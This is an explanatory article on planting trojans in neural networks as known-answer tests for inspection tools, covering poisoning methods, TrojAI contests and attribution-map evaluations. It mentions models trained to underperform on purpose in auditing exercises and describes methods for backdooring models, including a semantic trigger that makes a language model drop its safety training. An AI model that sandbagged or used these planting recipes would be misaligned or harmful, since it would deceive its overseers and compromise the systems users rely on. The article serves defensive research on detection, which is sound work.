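# Planted trojans as tests of interpretability and model inspection tools

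## What a planted trojan is and why it can test an inspection tool

A trojan, or backdoor, is a rule that someone has planted in a neural network. When a chosen feature appears in the input, the network gives a chosen wrong output, and otherwise it works as usual. Trojans began as a security problem, but people who build tools for inspecting neural networks now plant trojans to test those tools, since whoever planted the rule knows what a good tool should find.

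Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a typical example in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They started with a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, and trained it further to label photographs containing a fork as cicadas. To do this, they changed the labels of some photographs that already contained a fork, leaving the images themselves unaltered. The finished network still classifies other photographs about as well as before. An inspector who hasn't been told the rule has to find out that it exists and what it is.

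### The parts of a trojan

The fork here is the trigger, the input feature that activates the trojan, and "cicada" is the target, the class that the trigger makes the network output. Some trojans also have a source class, and the trigger works only on inputs of that class. In one of the 12 trojans that Casper and colleagues planted, a strawberry patch makes the network label a red wolf as a goose. They trained the network to ignore the same patch on pictures of anything else. The fork has no source class, so it can work on any photograph.

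The fork trigger does not always work. Its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the target output, is only 30.8%. A smiley-face patch from the same set, with "bullfrog" as its target, reaches 95.8%. Planting the trojans lowered the network's clean accuracy, the share of untriggered inputs it gets right, by 2.9 percentage points.

A useful test model needs a trigger that works reliably and good performance on inputs without the trigger. If the trigger rarely works, the inspector has little to find, and if the network is badly damaged, it no longer resembles the networks people want to inspect. *How to train your model organism* (2026) sets similar conditions for language models with planted behaviours. The model must reliably show the behaviour when the trigger is present and keep the general abilities of the model it came from.

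Researchers planted trojans in neural networks before anyone used them to test inspection tools. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with the first hidden trojan in a neural network, in 2013. The best-known early demonstration came four years later, in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Training was expensive, so many users paid others to do it, and the three researchers worried that those others might be dishonest. They trained a detector of American traffic signs to classify a stop sign with a small yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign, which it did 90.3% of the time. Its accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained detector. When they stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

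Security research on trojans then grew quickly. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) used the same yellow squares to introduce TrojAI, a programme of detection contests funded by the US intelligence services' research agency. Triggers have since appeared in text, and *You Are the Trigger* lists some unusual ones, including short strings scattered across a conversation and the act of fine-tuning the model.

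### Why ordinary test data miss it

The usual way to check a network is to measure its accuracy on examples held back from training. Gu and colleagues framed the attacker's task around this check. The buyer accepts the network only if its accuracy on held-out data reaches some level *a\**. The attacker must deliver a network that reaches *a\** and gives a different answer from an honestly trained network on every input with the trigger. The buyer checks only the first condition. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner. The trojaned networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above the honest network's and sometimes slightly below it. On images with the pixel, they gave the attacker's label more than 99.9% of the time.

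No handwritten digit in the buyer's collection has that pixel, so the test could not have caught the trojan. Forks do appear in ordinary photographs, but too rarely to help much. Casper and colleagues relabelled about one training picture in 1,500 to plant the fork rule. If forks are as common in ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, roughly 33 of those contain one, and at an ASR of 30.8% the network would label about ten of them as cicadas. Those ten errors would lower accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points and would be spread among thousands of ordinary mistakes, so nobody would notice them without already suspecting forks. An inspector could not detect even the 2.9-point loss of clean accuracy without an earlier version of the network to compare.

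Stephen Casper told the interviewer Daniel Filan that a network that passes its test set is not necessarily doing well. He also described finding trojans as a problem for interpretability (the study of what networks compute and why) and removing them as a problem of robustness.

### What a known answer adds

Interpretability tools produce explanations that are hard to check. Suppose a tool generates an image that strongly excites the "cicada" output of an ordinary network, and the image shows thin parallel metallic prongs. The network may confuse cutlery with insects, or the prongs may be a badly drawn wing or an artefact of how the tool makes images. The inspector can argue for any of these, and so can a reader who wants the tool to work.

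When the planted trigger is a fork, the correct answer is known. A picture of prongs is right, and a picture of a cicada wing is a miss, even though it may accurately show how the network recognises cicadas. This is the main reason Casper and colleagues give for using trojans. They liken the search to hunting for an unknown bug that no test set contains, except that the experimenter can tell when an interpretation is correct. A known answer also makes it possible to compare different tools on the same test, which matters because most evaluations in the field have been ad hoc, as Casper and colleagues complain.

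It is less clear how much a failure proves. Casper and colleagues are unsure that a poor result on 12 trojans and a multiple-choice survey should count strongly against a tool. A success is also limited evidence, because networks tend to learn planted associations very strongly and real flaws may be harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises the same doubt for language models, where results can vary a good deal with how the experimenter trained the behaviour in.

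### Four questions under one name

"Finding the trojan" can mean finding out whether the model has one, what its target is, what its trigger is, or which internal parts of the network carry it. Each question requires different evidence, and a tool may do well on one and be useless for the rest.

An inspector can only judge whether a model is trojaned by comparing it with clean models, in which nobody planted anything. A suspicious score means little until the inspector knows how often clean models score as high. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on TrojAI, describes false alarms as a major problem throughout. A badly trained network that keeps confusing two classes looks much like a trojaned one. So does a sound network given an adversarial example, an input that someone optimised after training to fool it. The organisers tried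 to make their models accurate and resistant to such inputs, but the confusion with trojans persisted.

Finding the target requires comparing outputs within one model. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes how Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger for each class, measures the size of each trigger, and looks for an outlier. If a tiny change makes the model label almost every input "cicada", while every other class needs a large change, "cicada" is the suspected target.

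A candidate trigger can be checked in two ways, which can disagree. Experimenters can insert it into fresh inputs and see whether the model produces the target output, or they can compare it with the trigger they planted. A swirl of coloured pixels might produce "cicada" every time and look nothing like the planted fork. Casper and colleagues used the second check. They showed people the images each tool had produced and asked them to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a contest on the same task, which set a new record but still did not achieve reliable diagnosis.

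Locating the internal parts that carry a trojan's effect takes an intervention. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in their traffic-sign network that became active only when the sticker was present. These neurons might have responded to the sticker without causing the wrong answer, so they multiplied the weights leading into them by a factor of up to 100, then retrained the network's final layers on Swedish signs. Accuracy on signs with the sticker fell from 61.6% without the multiplication to 30.8% at the highest factor. The neurons evidently do carry the trojan's effect, though accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 59.4%. Other trojans may have no dedicated parts. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) warns that trojans planted during a language model's initial training may use the same parts as its normal processing, in which case a search for abnormal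 activity would miss them.

### What the inspector has to work with

Experiments also differ in what they give the inspector. At a minimum, the inspector can send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Most tools for image networks also need the weights. The experimenter may also supply clean data or triggered data, and triggered data reveal a lot about the trojan. Some experiments provide a reference model, which is a clean model that the inspector can compare with the suspect one. The most helpful resource is a library of models labeled as trojaned or clean.

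These differences can affect scores more than differences between tools do. In its first round in 2020, TrojAI released 1,000 labelled models for contestants to learn from; in some later rounds it released only two, one clean and one trojaned. Reese and colleagues add that detection became "significantly easier" when all the models came from a single public source model, because contestants could compare each suspect model with the source. A detector's high score in a round with 1,000 labelled models is weak evidence of how it would perform on a single unfamiliar network.

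The experiment with the fork also gave different tools different levels of access. Casper and colleagues gave the attribution tools images that already contained a trigger. They gave the synthesis tools no triggered images but aimed them at the right target class, so the people in the survey never had to discover that "cicada" was the suspect output. Comparing tools is still informative when the one with more help does worse, but if it does better, the help may be the whole explanation.

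Language models add a further complication because an inspector can talk to them. *AuditBench* (2026) cites one exercise in which three of four teams uncovered a planted objective, and another in which query access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. The exercises differed in both access and planted behaviour, so access alone may not explain the contrast. *Pando* (2026) describes the opposite difficulty. An auditor with unlimited queries can often draw the secret out directly, which makes it hard to tell what the interpretability tool contributed. A sensible remedy, adopted in *Would this change your answer?*, is to run the same investigator with and without the tool and count only the improvement.

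The main families of tools line up with the four questions and the levels of access roughly as follows.

| Family | How it works | What it usually needs | What it can help to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | Mark the parts of one input that most influenced the output | Weights and a triggered input | The trigger |
| Feature synthesis | Generates inputs from scratch that produce a chosen activation or output | Weights and a suspected target | The trigger |
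| Trigger inversion | Optimises a change to inputs until it forces a chosen output | Weights and clean data | The target, the trigger and, by comparing classes, whether there is a trojan |
| Weight meta-classifiers | Learn from many labelled models to tell trojaned from clean ones by their weights or responses | A library of labelled models | Whether there is a trojan |
| Linear probes | Train a linear classifier on a model's internal activations | Weights and labelled inputs | Internal traces of the trojan |
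| Sparse autoencoders | Rewrite activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary | Weights and plenty of data | The internal parts |

The last two appear mostly in work on language models. For example, *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to locate and control trigger mechanisms. As with the neurons in *BadNets*, a feature active on triggered prompts may only detect the trigger, and an experimenter has to switch it off to learn whether it also causes the behaviour.

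### Scoring a detector: ROC-AUC

Detectors that only classify models as trojaned or clean usually give each model a score. The standard summary of those scores is the ROC-AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen trojaned model above a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

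A detector might give three trojaned models scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean models scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The trojaned model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a trojaned and a clean model, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. (A tie would count as half.) ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all six would leave it unchanged, although a rule that flags every model scoring above 0.5 would then flag none.

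TrojAI adopted the measure because it does not depend on scale. The programme had first used cross-entropy, which punishes a confident wrong answer very heavily. Reese and colleagues recount that teams spent much of their effort adjusting their probabilities and clipping the extreme ones, when the organisers wanted to know whether the teams could tell trojaned models from clean ones.

A drawback of ROC-AUC is that it doesn't account for how common trojans are. About half the models in the TrojAI collections had one. Suppose a fairly good detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If someone runs it on 1,000 downloaded models, ten of which are trojaned, it catches nine of the ten but also flags 99 clean models, so only about one in twelve flagged models is trojaned.

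## How triggers are planted in image and language models

Most people who plant a trojan change some of the training data rather than editing the network's weights directly, so the network learns the trojan during ordinary training. This method is called data poisoning. The network has to fit both the altered and unaltered examples, and the easiest way to do that is usually to learn a rule that links the trigger to the target.

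### Poisoning step by step

To plant a trigger in a network that classifies handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues copied a random share of the training images, added the bright pixel to each copy, and gave the copies the label they wanted the network to produce. They then put the copies into the training set and retrained the network without changing its architecture. In some runs they also had to adjust the step size or batch size to get the training error to settle.

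The planter then measures clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). The ASR excludes test images that already belong to the target class, because the network can label those correctly even if the trigger has no effect. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) aimed for a high ASR, for example above 90%, while keeping accuracy on ordinary test images above 95%.

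The same method can plant more elaborate rules. Gu and colleagues trained one network to label each digit as the next one up when the trigger was present. This worked on more than 99% of triggered images without raising the average error on clean ones.

Gu and colleagues found that altering 10% of the training set was enough to plant a trigger in their digit classifier. Altering a larger share made the trigger more reliable but raised the error on clean images. Chen and colleagues needed far fewer examples to attack face recognition systems, assuming that the attacker knew neither the network nor the rest of the training data. About 50 altered photographs gave an attack success rate above 90%, and five were enough when the trigger was one particular photograph, allowing for some random noise.

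Someone who tries to plant a trojan without measuring its attack success rate (ASR) may label a clean model as poisoned. This kind of mislabeling happened in TrojAI's first round. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, a data sheet from the US standards institute that ran the tests, reports a bug in the code that inserted triggers. The bug caused the answer key to list four released models and two test models as poisoned although they contained no trigger. A detector that correctly called those models clean would have lost points.

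### Patches and blends

The most common image trigger is a patch pasted over part of the picture. The formula is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

Here x is the original image, an array of pixel values, and t is an array of the same size that holds the trigger. The mask m is 1 where the trigger covers the image and 0 everywhere else. The sign ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. In the resulting image, x′, the trigger's pixels replace the original ones wherever m is 1, and all other pixels stay the same.

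A blended trigger covers the whole image faintly:

x′ = (1 − a)x + a·t

The blend ratio a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the trigger shows. If a pixel has the value 200 in the original and 50 in the trigger, a patch changes it to 50, while a blend with a = 0.2 changes it to 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 50 = 170. Blending is the same operation as patching with a mask that equals a at every pixel.

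Chen and colleagues introduced blending to hide the trigger from anyone looking through the training data. They blended a Hello Kitty cartoon or a pattern of random noise into photographs of faces. The attack success rate (ASR) rises with a, the trigger's weight in the blend, so an attacker can use a small a in the poisoned training images, where a person might notice the pattern, and a larger a when activating the trojan. Chen and colleagues also pasted pictures of glasses onto faces, so that an attacker could later activate the trojan by wearing a real pair.

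Someone who plants a trojan to test an inspection tool usually has no reason to make the trigger imperceptible. If people must name the trigger from the tool's output, it has to be something they can name. Casper and colleagues therefore chose visible triggers that the public would easily recognise, though they note that security researchers worry most about imperceptible ones.

### Styles, objects and meanings

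Unlike patches and blends, which add the same array t to every image, a style trigger makes a change that depends on the image. The planter uses style transfer, which redraws one picture in the textures and colours of another while keeping its content. A photograph of a ladle redrawn in the style of wood grain still shows a ladle, but every part of the picture looks different. A tool that searches for a small, fixed patch therefore cannot find the trigger.

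A semantic trigger is defined by its meaning, such as any pair of sunglasses or any text about a certain subject, so two examples may have hardly a pixel or word in common. The planter needs many varied examples, which used to mean taking new photographs. Emily Wenger and co-workers needed more than 3,000 photographs to train face recognition networks to respond to real objects such as sunglasses and bandanas.

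Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, found a way to use everyday objects as triggers without taking new photographs. Large image collections already contain many pictures with two or more objects. If some pictures of guitars also show jeans, the planter can relabel only those pictures. Jeans become the trigger, and nobody has to edit an image. This is a natural-feature trigger, like the fork that Casper and colleagues used.

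Objects often appear together in pictures, so the network can learn the wrong trigger. If the relabelled pictures of guitars and motorcycles also tend to show the same third object, the network may attach the target label to that object instead of the jeans. Wenger and colleagues dealt with this by drawing the collection as a graph, with a point for each kind of object and a line between two objects that appear together. Thicker lines mean more shared pictures. They looked for a trigger with many strong connections, then chose classes connected to the trigger but seldom to one another.

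The researchers tested the method on ten-class problems from a public image collection, poisoning 20% of the training data. The trojaned networks classified 72% of clean images correctly and gave the target label on 68% of triggered ones. Without the step that separates the classes, these figures fell to 58% and 63%. Untrojaned networks classified 79% of clean images correctly, so the trojan lowered clean accuracy by 7 percentage points even when that step was included.

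Whoever plants a trojan knows which rule produced the labels, but the network may have learned a slightly different one, so the claim that a planted trojan comes with a known answer may not fully hold. The two rules are probably very close when the trigger is a pasted smiley face. This is less certain when the trigger is a fork, because forks tend to appear near plates and food, and the network could have learned to respond to those too.

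### The 12 trojans in one ImageNet network

Casper and colleagues planted patch, style and natural-feature triggers in one ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image classifier. They fine-tuned a trained copy for two epochs, or two passes through the ImageNet training set. They picked each trojan's target class at random from the 1,000 available, and its source class too if it had one. Random choice makes a natural connection between trigger and target unlikely, so an inspector cannot guess the trigger by thinking about the target.

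| Type | Trigger | Works on | Target | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji | Any image | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Patch | Clownfish | Any image | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Patch | Green star | Wallet | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Patch | Strawberry | Red wolf | Goose | 92.0% |
| Style | Jaguar | Any image | Vizsla (a dog) | 98.1% |
| Style | Elephant skin | Any image | Ice cream | 100% |
| Style | Jellybeans | Piggy bank | Ruler | 96.0% |
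| Style | Wood grain | Ladle | Capuchin (a monkey) | 82.0% |
| Natural feature | Fork | Any image | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Natural feature | Apple | Any image | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Natural feature | Sandwich | Any image | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Natural feature | Donut | Any image | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

For the patch trojans, Casper and colleagues poisoned one image in 3,000, or roughly 430 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. Each patch measured 64 by 64 pixels on an image of 224 by 224, about 8% of the area. They varied the patch's colours, added random noise and placed it at random. They also blurred its edges, so that m in the patch formula falls gradually from 1 to 0. Without the blurring, the network might have learned to respond to any sharp-edged square, and the experimenters would have marked a tool wrong for correctly producing a picture of one.

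The style trojans used the same rate of one in 3,000. For the natural features, a separate trained network detected forks, apples, sandwiches and donuts in the photographs, none of which is an ImageNet class. Casper and colleagues set its detection thresholds to relabel about one image in 1,500 for each trigger, or roughly 850 photographs.

Half of the patch and style trojans have a source class, and these need extra training examples. If the planter only pasted strawberries onto pictures of red wolves and labeled them "goose", every strawberry in the training data would go with a goose label, and the network could learn that strawberries mean goose, whatever the animal. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues added a balancing example for every poisoned one: a picture from another class with the same strawberry on it and its correct label. The strawberry alone is then not enough to predict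 the label, so the network has to use the combination of strawberry and wolf. They included such trojans because some real failures also come from unusual combinations of features.

Patch and style triggers have attack success rates of 82 to 100%, while natural features reach 31 to 43%, despite having about twice as many poisoned examples. The likely reason is that a pasted smiley face looks nearly the same every time, while a fork may be tiny, half hidden or seen from the side. The detector that chose the training pictures must also have made some mistakes. The rest of the photograph can favor another class too, as when a plate of pasta gives the network plenty of evidence for a food class and none for a cicada, the target class. Wenger and colleagues got 68% with natural objects, but they had ten classes and poisoned a fifth of the data.

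A trigger with a high attack success rate can still be hard for people to recognise, as the style trojans later showed. Casper and colleagues suggest that the natural-feature trojans may be the most realistic, since any network trained on ImageNet learns to associate forks with food much as theirs learned to associate forks with cicadas.

The same network also contained four secret natural-feature trojans that Casper and colleagues kept for their 2024 competition, with attack success rates of 17.6 to 40%. The 2.9-point drop in clean accuracy was therefore measured with all 16 trojans in place, and some of it may come from the extra training itself.

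### TrojAI's image triggers

Casper and colleagues put many trojans in one network, but TrojAI needed thousands of networks, so its test team built an automatic pipeline. NIST drew invented traffic signs, placed them on photographs of roads and added rain, fog, tilt and noise. In the first round, the trigger was a single-colour polygon with three to 12 sides, placed somewhere on the sign and covering around 6% or 20% of it. The team poisoned around 10% or 50% of the images in the target class. Each network had five classes, so if the classes were of equal size, roughly 2% or 10% of all the training images were poisoned, compared with 0.03% for Casper and colleagues' patch trojans.

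The second round added filters like those in photo apps. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* lists five, among them Gotham, Nashville and Toaster, which change the colours of the whole image. Like style transfer, they leave no patch, and Reese and colleagues single them out as a problem for detection methods that assume a compact trigger. The networks in this round had 5 to 25 classes, and a trigger could affect one, two or all of them.

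In later image rounds, the triggers had more conditions. Some polygons worked only in a certain place, such as the lower left of the sign, and others only in a certain colour. One network could hold up to four triggers, each with its own source and target, and two triggers could send the same source class to different targets. The team also put triggers on signs of other classes and kept the correct labels, so that the network would not treat the polygon by itself as a signal. Casper and colleagues used the same kind of balancing.

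The programme later moved on to networks that locate objects in a scene. Besides causing a wrong classification, a trigger could make these networks overlook an object, report one that wasn't there, or draw the box around an object in the wrong place. In one example, the network draws a box around every zebra in a herd except the one with a patch on it.

### Triggers in text

Text triggers are inserted or altered words instead of pixels. *BadNL* (2020) describes three types in experiments on sentiment analysis and machine translation. A character trigger changes the spelling of a word, sometimes in a way readers cannot see. A word trigger is a word chosen from the model's vocabulary, and a sentence trigger is an added sentence.

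TrojAI used words and short phrases as triggers in language models. Reese and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing them. A string of random words will rarely set off the trojan by accident, but a reader is likely to notice it. A common idiom attracts less attention, but an innocent user may type it. The programme had no text trigger that changed the style of an entire passage, as the photo filters did for images.

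Its April 2024 round used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an openly available language model from Meta. According to NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, each trigger was a word or phrase that should make the model reply with a certain output. The team retrained all the weights in half of the models. For the other half it used LoRA, which needs less computing power and trains a small set of additional weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. Reese and colleagues report that 1 or 2% of the training data was poisoned.

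Because these triggers had fixed wording, an inspector could get the model to write them out. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", a phrase that appeared often in the training data used to plant the trojan and rarely in the model's other training data. The model had memorised the phrase as well as the response, so when given only "mercury", it would supply the other two words.

The team responded by changing what the model learned to produce. They had another Llama model write poisoned answers to many questions, then trained on both the clean and the poisoned versions. The trigger was still an exact word or phrase, but the response was now a kind of behaviour. In one case, the model answered the question correctly and then moved into an advertisement for an invented product. The model wrote new advertisements to suit new questions, so it had learned more than a list of fixed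 replies.

A planter can also edit the weights directly instead of retraining the model. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, a method by Li and co-workers that treats part of a language model as a lookup table. The planter finds the internal signal that the trigger produces, works out what the table would have to return for the model to give the target output, and solves an equation for the change in weights. The method needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, and ASR was often close to 100% with almost no loss of ordinary performance. Grimes and co-workers used a similar method to plant a semantic trigger, in which a prompt about computer science, however worded, makes the model drop its safety training.

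Editing a model's weights could be especially useful for testing tools that look for the internal parts of a trojan, because the planter knows which weights changed. After data poisoning, the planter knows the trigger and the target but still has to find where the trojan is in the model.

### Which models TrojAI admitted

Planting a trigger often fails or damages the model, so TrojAI set minimum standards. In the first two image rounds, the networks had to classify more than 99% of signs correctly. A question-answering round in August 2023 used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the expected one. A trojaned model had to score above 0.75 on both clean questions and triggered ones, where the expected answer was the planted one.

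For the April 2024 round, a trojaned model needed an attack success rate above 0.95 on every trigger it contained and a score above 0.38 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Guessing would score 0.25, so the MMLU threshold excluded badly damaged models without requiring very good ones. The team trained 209 models for the round and tested contestants on 12.

These rules appear to shape the contest substantially by excluding models that had only partly learned their trojans. Reese and colleagues re-examined question-answering models that had passed the clean test but failed the triggered one. Most scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on triggered questions, and none scored above 0.6. Kristopher Reese, the programme's manager, told AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, that TrojAI concentrated on "reliable triggers" and estimated that some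 of its models had an attack success rate of 90 to 95%.

The 0.95 rule is sensible for a contest, but it selects for strong trojans. Only five of the 12 trojans in Casper and colleagues' network would have met it, and all four natural-feature trojans would have fallen far short.

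## Whether attribution maps point to a visible trigger

Attribution maps mark the parts of an input that most influenced the output. If a smiley-face patch on a photograph makes the model output "bullfrog", a good map should highlight the patch. Patch trojans make this easy to check, because whoever added the patch knows which pixels it covers. Researchers have run versions of this check since 2020, with mostly disappointing results.

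### How a map is computed

An image classifier gives every class a score and outputs the class with the highest one. Let F_c(x) be the score of class c for an image x. The simplest map, often called saliency, uses the plain gradient of that score:

Mᵢ = |∂F_c(x)/∂xᵢ|

Each xᵢ is one pixel value, and Mᵢ measures how fast the score changes when that pixel changes slightly.

Looking only at slight changes can mislead. Suppose the bullfrog score rises by 10 points as a trigger pixel brightens from 0 to 0.5, then stays level up to 1. At a brightness of 1 the gradient is zero, although the score would fall by 10 points if the pixel went dark. Integrated gradients, one of 15 methods that Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, compared, avoids this problem. It starts from a baseline image b, often all black, and averages the gradient along the straight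 path from b to x:

Mᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F_c(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ] dα

In the example, the slope is 20 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is 10 and the pixel has changed by 1, so Mᵢ = 10. But with a black baseline, a black pixel always gets a score of zero, so the map cannot mark a black trigger.

Grad-CAM uses the output of the network's last convolutional layer, a stack of small grids that each record where in the image some learned feature appears. It weights each grid by how strongly the class score depends on it, adds the grids and stretches the sum to the size of the image. In a ResNet-50 the grids are 7 by 7, so each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels and the map is blurry. Guided backpropagation gives sharper maps by passing only positive signals back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the two maps.

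Occlusion, which needs no gradients, slides a blank window across the image and records how far the class score drops at each position. If the "bullfrog" score drops sharply whenever the window covers the smiley face, the map highlights it. LIME, a related method, hides many combinations of regions and fits a simple linear model to the results. Both methods are slow because they run the network many times for one map.

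### The comparison with an edge detector

Casper and colleagues tested attribution maps under favourable conditions, assuming that an engineer already has images containing the trigger and wants to know which part causes the wrong output. They applied 16 methods from Captum, an open-source library, to their trojaned ResNet-50 and to a VGG-19 (an older 19-layer classifier) with the same patch trojans. They left out the style trojans, which have no location for a map to highlight.

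For each of 100 images with a patch, the correct map was a mask with ones on the patch and zeros elsewhere. Each method's score was the pixel-by-pixel Pearson correlation between its map and this mask. A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means no linear relation. The baseline was an edge detector, which marks places where the image changes sharply. It doesn't use the network, so it produces the same map for a trojaned network and a clean one.

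| Compared with the edge detector | Methods |
|---|---|
| Consistently better | Occlusion |
| Modestly better on average | Plain gradient, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME, Shapley value sampling |
| Not better on average | Integrated gradients, Guided Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, DeepLift, GradientSHAP, KernelSHAP, deconvolution, LRP, input × gradient, among others |

Five of the six methods that beat the baseline work by changing parts of the image and observing the output. The sixth is the plain gradient, so the refinements in integrated gradients and similar methods brought no visible benefit here.

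The choice of score affects this ranking a good deal. The first version of *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured the average absolute difference between map and mask. By that measure, most methods beat the edge detector most of the time but almost always lost to a blank map. Occlusion was the only method that often beat the blank map.

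A blank map has an average error of only about 0.08, because the patch covers about 8% of the image. A map with the value 1 all over the patch and 0.1 everywhere else would show the patch clearly, yet its average error is about 0.09, slightly worse than the blank map's. This second map's correlation with the mask is a perfect 1. Correlation is therefore the better measure for this purpose, though it has problems too.

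### What losing to an edge detector means

An edge detector can score well because a pasted cartoon has many edges. If it marks 30% of the pixels inside the patch and 10% of those outside, its correlation with the mask is about 0.17, even though it uses no information about the network. An attribution method that scores no higher than this does not show that its map reflects the trojan, since the map may be bright over the smiley face only because the face is visually striking.

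Some methods behave rather like edge detectors. Adebayo and colleagues took a trained VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19, and replaced its weights with random values, layer by layer from the top. The network could no longer classify anything, but the maps from guided backpropagation and several similar methods hardly changed. Those maps evidently depend little on the upper layers, where the network combines features into a decision.

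A map can still be useful if it scores below the edge detector. A map that marks just 100 pixels, all inside the patch, has a correlation of about 0.15 with the mask. That is lower than the edge detector's score in the example above, but the map would still show a person where the trigger is. Casper and colleagues similarly note in the first version of their paper that a map need not fill the whole patch to be informative. The mask also assumes that every pixel of the patch matters equally. If the network responds mainly to the smiley's eyes, a map that marks only the eyes is more accurate than the mask, but it scores lower than a map that marks the whole patch.

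The test therefore gives good reason to distrust most of these maps as evidence of what the network uses. It is weaker evidence about whether the maps would help a person find a patch, because the scoring did not involve people looking at them.

### Size, position and the choice of method

Casper and colleagues tested patches of a single size, but an earlier study varied both size and position. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, trained 36 trojaned networks of three designs. Half had one target and a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide as the trigger, placed either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other half had eight targets each, with triggers that differed in texture, colour or shape.

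They ran seven attribution methods on 100 test images and drew a box around the brightest region of each map. They then measured overlap, which is the area shared by this box and the true trigger box divided by the total area they cover. A box of the right size, shifted sideways by half its width, would score only 0.33. They also measured a recovery rate, which is how often the network returned to the correct label after they replaced the pixels inside the detected box with those of the original image.

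The results for ResNet-50 with a trigger at a random position come closest to the setting that Casper and colleagues used.

| Method | Overlap, 20-pixel trigger | Overlap, 60-pixel trigger | Recovery, 20-pixel trigger | Recovery, 60-pixel trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.27 | 0.49 | 45% | 71% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 0.55 | 77% | 75% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.40 | 97% | 47% |
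| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 0.65 | 85% | 87% |
| Occlusion | 0.68 | 0.11 | 92% | 15% |
| Feature ablation | 0.21 | 0.40 | 46% | 52% |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.43 | 98% | 69% |

Of the methods tested here, occlusion has the best overlap with the small trigger and by far the worst with the large one, though it clearly outperformed the others on Casper and colleagues' 64-pixel patches with the same type of network. The size of the occluding window may explain this. If the window is much smaller than the trigger, the uncovered part can still activate the trojan, so the class score barely drops and the map stays dark. Lin and colleagues used default settings and acknowledge that others could have given better results. They also found that occlusion did better when the trigger sat in the corner, where it scored 0.54 for the 60-pixel square. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger's size would have to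 try several window sizes.

No method had the best overlap across all 36 networks. LIME had the highest recovery rate on 14 of the 18 networks with several targets, often reaching 100%, and Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME could uncover whole triggers. But a high recovery rate can come from a box that is far too big, because replacing most of the picture with the original would remove almost any trigger without locating it. On one VGG-16 with triggers of different shapes, LIME restored the correct label every time with an overlap of only 0.18.

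### Maps that mark a trigger the network ignores

An attribution map is useful evidence of a trojan only if it looks different for a network that has none. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using networks that had learned a planted shortcut. The shortcut was a hospital tag on an X-ray, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared with a single class in the training data. The study does not call these shortcuts trojans, but its test for a successful plant is an attack success rate. Adding the shortcut to images from other classes had to make the network assign more than 85% of them to the linked class. In the normal networks used for comparison, fewer than 10% were reassigned this way.

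The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using structural similarity, a measure that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Plain-gradient maps scored 0.71 for dog-breed classifiers that relied on the tag and 0.76 for normal networks shown the same tagged pictures. Integrated-gradients maps scored 0.79 and 0.77, respectively. The maps marked the tag about equally well whether or not the network used it, so they could not distinguish the networks that relied on it from those that did not. This is stronger evidence than the edge-detector comparison because it directly shows maps marking a tag that the network does not use.

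The gap was wider on bone-age X-rays, for example 0.67 against 0.46 with integrated gradients, so the maps carried some information there. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, which has no conspicuous pixels to mark.

The results of the earlier study by Adebayo and colleagues had seemed more encouraging. They put every bird in a training set in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it sorted pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97% accuracy. All 15 attribution methods produced maps whose structural similarity to the expected answer was between 0.78 and 0.98.

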